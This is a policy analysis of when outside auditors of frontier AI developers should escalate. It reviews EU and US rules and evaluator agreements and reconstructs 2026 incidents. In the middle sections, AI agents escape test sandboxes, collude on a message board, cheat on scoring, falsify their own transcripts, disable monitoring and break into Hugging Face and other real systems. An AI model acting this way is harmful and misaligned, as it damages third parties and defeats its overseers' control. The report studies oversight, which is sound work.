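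Signing is voluntary, but the Commission warned in its July 2025 guidelines that developers who don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about them. The lighter treatment of signatories is a bit like the smaller samples that ISO's standard allows for reliable factories, except that developers get it for making a commitment rather than for having a good record.

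### From an alert to an evaluation

Articles 90 to 93 of the Act set out how the Commission can go further:

| Article | Condition | Who decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90: qualified alert | The scientific panel suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk class | The panel sends the alert, and the Commission decides whether to act | Any of the powers below |
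| 91: request for information | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance, or the panel needs it for its work | The Commission | The developer supplies documents and answers by a deadline |
| 92: evaluation | Information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | The AI Office, after consulting a board of the member states | Tests of the model, with access that can include source code |
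| 93: measures | The Commission considers them necessary and appropriate | The Commission | The developer fixes the problem, or restricts, withdraws or recalls the model |

The scientific panel is a group of independent experts the Commission selects. An alert from the panel has to give the facts and the panel's reasons. It doesn't oblige the Commission to act, so it works like a pilot's report of a problem with a ship, which allows an extra inspection without requiring one.

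The two conditions in Article 92 work differently. Before inspecting a model to check whether its developer has followed the rules, the AI Office must find that the information it has already gathered isn't enough. This keeps the Office from demanding source code when a document would answer the question. But it also gives a developer with thorough paperwork a good argument against inspection, even if the paperwork is wrong. Paris MoU inspectors had the same problem in their ballast water campaign.

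Under the other condition, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the panel, even if there is no gap in the paperwork. The wording leaves room to act without an alert, for instance after a press report or a complaint. This route is more useful for a regulator worried about a specific danger.

Once an evaluation begins, the Commission can test the model through a programming interface or other technical means, or appoint outside experts to do it. Article 92 itself doesn't mention entering a developer's offices or interviewing its staff. Those steps matter if the problem lies in how the company operates, as it did with the undocumented removals at Boeing.

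A developer can't lawfully refuse any of this. If it withholds information or access, or gives misleading answers, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The developer can contest the decision in court. Before it uses its powers, the AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which can settle a misunderstanding quickly but also lets a reluctant company delay.

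The Commission needs stronger evidence for some measures than for others. It can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. If the developer offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This de-escalation can come before anyone has checked that the commitments worked, whereas a reactor in Column 4 stays there until NRC inspectors have confirmed the improvements.

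All these triggers allow a deeper look without requiring one, and none sets a numerical threshold. This flexibility suits a technology whose failures are hard to predict. But the panel could easily miss slow degradation, because it needs a risk concrete enough to identify. The four articles don't require the AI Office to compare a developer with its own past record, although the six-monthly reports would help it do so.

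The Act also has a gap for models that a company does not release. Its duties apply to models on the EU market, and recital 97 excludes some models used for purely internal processes. The Code partly fills this gap because its signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's development.

### Incident reports under the Code

The Code gives developers deadlines for a first report to the AI Office, counted from the day they learn that their model was involved:

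- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

A developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For example, a developer that learns of a serious breach on 1 March and resolves it on 31 March should report it to the AI Office by 6 March and submit the final report by 30 May.

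These deadlines are short compared with the yearly review of coal mines, so reporting delays are unlikely to be the main problem. But the developer must first notice the incident and judge it serious. Mine operators in West Virginia were similarly responsible for reporting injuries and left some out. The Code also sets no number of reports after which the AI Office must evaluate a model. Ten reports in a year could lead to ten separate exchanges of letters, much as the FAA dealt one at a time with 16 problems with Boeing's removal procedure.

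### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including models that nobody outside the company can use.

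A "critical safety incident" triggers an additional report. Examples are a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and thereby makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. The developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

SB 53 doesn't provide for an inspection after the report. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the extra duties and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Developers can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions.

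A lawsuit can trigger a deeper look because each side can obtain documents and testimony from the other. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Litigation can overcome a company's refusal to cooperate, but it is slow and is used mainly to find evidence of past violations.

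New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. These audits are routine inspections, due whatever the developer's record. They would give outside auditors a regular chance to find problems the developer hadn't reported. But like MSHA's yearly reviews of mines, they could leave a new decline unnoticed for most of a year.

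Two other California bills introduced in 2025 are more about who does the checking. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Rules like these could make an auditor's findings more trustworthy, but a separate rule would have to define when an auditor should investigate further.

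### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

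The accord is therefore a promise of routine inspection. The company and its auditor have to agree separately on what the auditor sees and what happens when the auditor finds something. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its outside assessors in November.

### What outside testers could see before

Outsiders had tested frontier models for years, usually shortly before release. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June through a programming interface, under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI also gave METR a version of the model without safeguards and let it read the model's raw reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

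Voluntary testing can also stop just when a finding calls for more of it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before launch. The UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test whether the final version worked, but OpenAI could still release the model based on its own tests.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, concluded that outsiders need the same access as employees. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company, is supposed to have that access.

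### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise the same day. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work.

The six METR employees have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks (the danger that a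 model acts against its developer's intentions). Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share details when they really matter.

METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text.

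This agreement makes formal escalation less necessary. If METR's staff see something odd in one training run, they can look at another or ask the people who worked on both, without first negotiating a new project. Unlike a ship inspector, they do not have to show clear grounds. But they would still need Anthropic's cooperation if the explanation lay in customer data or the architecture.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom, because the company has created three tiers:

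| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations, with whatever access Anthropic grants | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

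New evaluators start with limited access while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills. Their access then increases with Anthropic's trust in them, whereas inspectors of reactors, ships and mines increase scrutiny based on evidence about the operator. If SecureBio found an alarming gap in the August report, that finding alone wouldn't move SecureBio to the second tier.

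Anthropic has reasons to be careful, because an evaluator who leaked a model's weaknesses could help criminals. But a separate rule could let an evaluator Anthropic already trusts with one subject follow a serious finding into related systems.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessments all cover models during training or internal use, stages at which outsiders previously had little access.

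| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly undermine their developer's control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, plus staff whom OpenAI selects |
| METR | Harmful behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | Saved versions of the model and records from that run |
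| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | What Goodfire calls "deep access" to internal models and systems |

In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It can also receive rewards for cheating, so METR's subject is important.

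Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed terms. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

Apollo can examine only the claims, models and periods that it and OpenAI have agreed on, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI can withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

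Apollo can suggest which employees it wants to talk to, but OpenAI chooses. If someone OpenAI didn't choose approaches the assessors, the assessors have to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story on Boise State Public Radio's site. An employee with a serious concern might well stay silent under this rule.

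*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publication. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can also redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can tell readers how much the redaction matters.

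Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a much shorter project, lasting six weeks. Goodfire's work, by contrast, is meant mainly to inform OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The work may make models safer, but a company's contractor isn't in a good position to act as its inspector.

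### Following a lead outside the agreed scope

Of the four, METR has the most freedom to follow up what it finds at OpenAI. Within the selected training run, it can set its own priorities and keep adjusting its searches and experiments. It can also test for a trend by comparing versions of the model saved at different points in the run. The leakage rules at Davis-Besse included no test for trends.

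If METR discovers that the model has learned to hide failed tests, it can look for every instance in the large run. But if it suspects that the model picked this up in an earlier, smaller run, it needs OpenAI's agreement to examine that run. OpenAI's protocols have sections on "scoping and iteration" and on resolving disputes, so assessors have a way to raise such requests. This is still weaker than the clear-grounds rule for ships, which gives the shipowner no say.

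On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI was treating Apollo's assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

Apollo could at least complain in public, because it had negotiated the right to describe the limits on its work. This right gives an assessor some leverage when it cannot demand access. The right works best if the company cares about its reputation and readers can tell an important restriction from a trivial one.

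### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics mostly compare the agreements with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, which would help an assessor learn about problems that nobody had thought to put in a report.

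Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, until OpenAI fired him. He called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. His dismissal gives him a reason to be hostile, but Transluce also says its access falls short of an employee's.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls too much of what the assessors examine and gives each different terms. It cites a footnote in which OpenAI says METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

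OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A spokesperson said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list, and could get official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for the safety claims.

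Anthropic had given METR something close to an employee's access a month earlier, so the lack of agreed standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less. A better defence of the narrower assessment is that METR may learn more from studying one important training run for months than from looking briefly at everything. That defence depends on choosing the right run, and OpenAI had a large say in the choice.

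Mowshowitz considers the agreements valuable, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but he also thinks they fail to keep Altman's promise. Both judgments seem correct, because OpenAI's assessors can see much more than METR could in June but still can't investigate everything the evidence points to.

Anthropic's closer arrangement has critics too. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo wants auditors to have access to people above all, but he worries that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The senior resident inspector's trust in the Davis-Besse plant offers some support for these concerns.

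Funding and the choice of evaluator raise further doubts. METR says it takes no funding from the large developers, though they give it free access to models. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for the first phase of its evaluation work, but says the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay. In both cases the developer picks its own assessors, whereas shipowners and mine operators cannot choose their government inspectors.

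### Why developers' capability thresholds don't bring inspectors

Developers also set thresholds of their own, which are easy to mistake for escalation triggers. A company's safety framework lists dangerous capabilities a model might develop and the protections the company will add if it does. In 2025, Anthropic said it would add security measures if a model could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

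Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that evaluators found Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic responded by applying stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, and released the model. The threshold that triggered these protections didn't give any outsider the right to check whether they worked.

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, regardless of how well the company controls it. If two developers have equally capable models and one of them ignores warnings from its monitoring system, both cross the threshold at the same time. The methane limits for coal mines also ignore how well an operator behaves, but a mine that exceeds them gets extra inspections.

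The developer also runs the tests, interprets them and can rewrite the thresholds. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, before it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4, its policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had also promised. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy again. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

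Some of these changes may be sensible, because nobody in 2023 could predict exactly which tests would be useful. But an operator that can move its own threshold can always avoid crossing it. SB 53 limits this a little by requiring a large developer to follow the framework it has published and explain any material change within 30 days. If the developer crosses its own threshold and doesn't add the promised protections, California can sue.

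## The 2026 AI agent break-ins and the warnings before them

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by writing and running programs. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on 21 July and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI's staff had seen several warning signs before the break-in, but no rule had required anyone outside the company to take a closer look.

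The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers so that the test would show the models' full abilities. It relied on an isolated environment, or sandbox, to contain them. The agents escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems.

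The agents were trying to cheat on the test. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that some of them may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board.

### When the developers found out

| Event | When the developer noticed | When it told others | Delay from event to disclosure |
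|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model built for long tasks gets out of its sandbox, before July | During monitored internal use | Public post on 20 July | Several weeks or more |
| Anthropic's models enter the systems of three organisations, from April | 24 July | Organisations from 27 July, public on 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet without permission, 26 May | An internal team saw some of it at about that time | August | More than two months |
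| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, public on 21 July | 10 days from the start |

The first case is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff had told a model to post some results only on the company's internal Slack. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up at that point. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused the model, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. The post doesn't date the pause, but access had resumed several weeks before 20 July.

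OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the search two days after the disclosure, and within a day it had found three incidents involving six runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the test instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. One model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

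The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything, so a trigger based on victims' complaints would not have fired. Ordinary sampling would probably have missed the incidents too. An inspector who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. With 10,000 runs, the chance would have been 36%.

Google had incidents in May. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. The government received notice of this 84 days later, on 10 September.

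Where the dates are known, most of the delay in telling the affected organisations came before the developer noticed the incident. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for at least 85 days, and Anthropic began telling the organisations within three days of discovering it. OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, and told Hugging Face the day it made the link. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery, like the one in the EU's Code of Practice, would have made little difference in either case.

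### What the outside investigators could see

After the break-in, OpenAI brought in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days on its premises over three visits.

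They read, or had AI agents read, about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and couldn't run the unreleased model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.

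For the investigators' first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted in a draft that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a broader search, which led them to revise the report substantially. This wider access depended on OpenAI's goodwill, since nothing in the agreement seems to have entitled them to it.

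The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. The agents recognised that this was outside their task. The investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, though OpenAI had initially said they were after the solutions.

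The three investigators could not read all this material themselves in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so AI agents did most of the reading. OpenAI provided free access to its models for this work, worth about $400,000. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.

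GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used for this reading, was also one of the two models in the attack. METR found that its output often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case did not explicitly describe an agent's behaviour as malicious and deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies but couldn't rule them out. Using a model from another developer might have reduced this problem, but it would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

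The transcripts were not fully reliable, because in about 7% of them an agent had falsified the record of its own actions. The falsifications that investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones.

The agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. It left out:

- how the behaviour arose in training
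- whether it belonged to a wider pattern of incidents
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs worked

Most of what is known about the warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI. METR has said a full investigation, including the search for causes in training, could take weeks or months (The Decoder).

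OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that any important removal is disclosed in the text. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but admit that they considered whether a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting. Inspectors with a legal right of entry have less reason to worry about this because they don't depend on invitations.

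### What would have fired before July

OpenAI's technical report makes it possible to set out what its staff knew, and when:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no wider response |
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
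| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and fixed the weaknesses it had found |
| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Nothing yet, though agents were on the internet again | |

A single-event trigger that required an outside examination after any unauthorised escape to the internet would have fired first. The sighting in late May would have set it off about 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face, and the long-task model's escape might have done so even sooner.

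A trigger based on a count of breaches would have fired later. If the rule had required a deeper look after three breaches of a test environment's limits within 90 days, the events of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July would have reached the threshold six days before the attack. If the long-task model's escape fell within the same 90 days, the rule would have fired on 27 June. But somebody would have had to record the cases in one place. On 5 July, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the message board, which responders had found eight days earlier. The signs at Davis-Besse stayed unconnected in much the same way.

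On 27 June, the decision to let the test continue was a matter of judgement. A mandatory trigger would have made that decision harder.

Scheduled inspections would have helped only by luck. If inspectors had visited on dates unrelated to events, the chance of a visit between 26 May and 11 July would have been about 50% with visits every three months and about 13% with yearly visits. Inspectors who came in that period would still have had to find the right logs.

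Almost no escalation trigger would have fired on the facts known outside OpenAI. Other developers saw the results that the long-task model posted in public, and some used them in their own work, but the results didn't reveal that the model had escaped to post them. METR was examining GPT-5.6 Sol that June, but through a programming interface, which wouldn't have shown it what was happening in OpenAI's internal tests. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, it didn't yet know whose agent it was.

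Like the methane limits for coal mines, a trigger could apply regardless of the developer's record. It could require extra inspection whenever a developer tests a model with strong hacking abilities and its safeguards off. That rule would have covered OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluations before anything went wrong. But an outsider could have applied it only if developers had to declare such tests, since one of the models in the July attack was an internal prototype.

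After 21 July, an informal trigger did work. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, which had contained the evidence since April. Similarly, in 2001, cracked nozzles at one nuclear plant led the NRC to ask about nozzles at others. A serious incident at one developer seems a good reason to check the rest, and outsiders can see this trigger.

### The problem of hindsight

These signs look clearer now than they did then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

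Working backwards from the break-in picks out the alerts that came before it and leaves out those that led nowhere. If the 27 June alert was one of 50 in a year, and the other 49 were harmless, a rule to stop testing at every alert would have interrupted 49 harmless tests to prevent one break-in. That might still be worth it, but nobody can judge the rule without knowing how many alerts were harmless.

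OpenAI also found no evidence that the agents' use of Hugging Face accounts on 26 May was connected to the July attack. If that use had set off an escalation trigger, inspectors might have gone to a different part of the company.

The hindsight objection is weakest for 5 July. OpenAI's responders opened a security incident that day after recognising that agents had taken control of an internal service. This was clearly serious even without knowing about Hugging Face. The company fixed the weaknesses it knew of and restarted its cyber evaluations two days later, and within a day agents had found another way out. A condition for restarting, such as an explanation of why the agents had taken control of the service, would have addressed this better than an earlier alarm.

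Even a prompt trigger would have left outsiders little time to investigate. The attack came six days after 5 July. The investigators who came later also spent six days on site, and they already knew what to look for. Outsiders arriving on 5 July would probably have prevented the break-in only if the tests had remained stopped while they worked.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to more of its training and testing. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff of 27 June would have needed a reason to let the activity continue. OpenAI is also writing severity-based triggers for behaviour such as attempts to get around boundaries, but the plan describes an internal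 response and doesn't commit the company to calling in outsiders.

### Signs that grew slowly

After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating had gradually increased over the training runs that led to the models involved. In one of those runs, the main model had also probed its surroundings more and more often. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour because it produced correct answers.

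A trend test could have caught this, but only if OpenAI had been taking measurements at the time. The result would also have depended on what OpenAI counted. During the training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly constant, while the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply.

Estimates can also vary a lot with the definition used. METR's main estimate is that at least 20% of the agents in its transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the record. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and also counted some other kinds of tampering, were around 50%. An escalation trigger set at 30% would have fired under the looser definition but not under the main one.

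All these measurements depend on reading a model's written reasoning. In July the reasoning was still very informative. The agents wrote openly about cheating and about deceiving the automated scorer, though METR often needed a lot of context to understand what they wrote.

This kind of supervision appears to be getting harder. According to California's complaint, as reported in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

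This makes a falling rate of detected cheating hard to interpret. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs and its reasoning reveals this 90% of the time. Monitors will detect cheating in 9% of runs. If a later model cheats in 20% of runs but reveals it only 40% of the time, they will detect it in 8%. The detected rate would fall slightly although cheating had doubled. English hospitals had a similar problem when their coding changed, and the Healthcare Commission dealt with it by checking figures that didn't depend on the codes. For AI agents, records of network traffic could provide a similar check if the agents can't alter them.

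Evaluators usually worry that a model that recognises a test will behave better than it would in real use, which makes a good result less informative. In Anthropic's incidents, the models instead behaved worse, attacking real systems while believing, at least at first, that they were in a simulation.

The model that published the malicious software reasoned early on that doing so on the real internet would be wrong. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the date was 2026. In the four runs that hit a single company, an older model eventually recognised that the target was real but continued anyway. The model stopped on its own only in the sixth run, which used Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic notes that newer models may be improving but that these cases were not a controlled comparison. Six runs are far too few to establish a trend.

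### What California alleges

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

The figure of 80 is California's allegation about what OpenAI told the state. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or what it counted as losing control. If it is roughly right, a trigger based on public reports would have missed most of the cases.

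OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that all the big AI developers had found. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Anthropic's similar incidents support the first part of his reply, but they don't settle whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

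The state's case depends partly on the warnings. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The events of 27 June and 5 July give some support to the first claim. The second needs more support, since OpenAI could have foreseen another escape without foreseeing that hundreds of agents would cooperate to attack another company.

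The complaint also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, an internal alert on 19 July started the investigation, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials the next day. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to give detailed information on dozens of other incidents. The lawsuit may reveal some of those details, but months after an inspector could have used them.

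## How an escalation rule for frontier AI audits could work

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff could let a test continue after an alert, and nobody outside the company had a right to ask why. Plans published that year would give outside auditors far more access to developers, but auditors would still need a rule for when to go beyond their routine checks.

### What the published proposals offer

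*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how much readers can rely on an audit, and higher levels need more time and access.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What can still escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The model, through a programming interface, and a little non-public information | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
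| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of training logs, records of earlier incidents, safety documents, staff | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced visits | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

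Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2, in the near term, for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They don't otherwise settle which level should apply to which developer. The levels describe how deep an audit goes, but someone still has to decide when a developer moves to a higher one.

The scheme proposed by Brundage and colleagues does include triggers for a new review. Auditors would assess slow-changing things, such as safety culture, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or an incident could prompt a separate review, and automatic monitoring would raise an alert when a system departed from its certified settings. Certificates would lapse or drop a level after a "material" change, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus yet on how large a change should require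 a new certification. They also want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry as problems emerge, which is in effect a permissive trigger.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, centres on publicly reported assessments of specific claims. The next day, Apollo published four claims that it thinks every safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) must make about models that secretly work against their developers.

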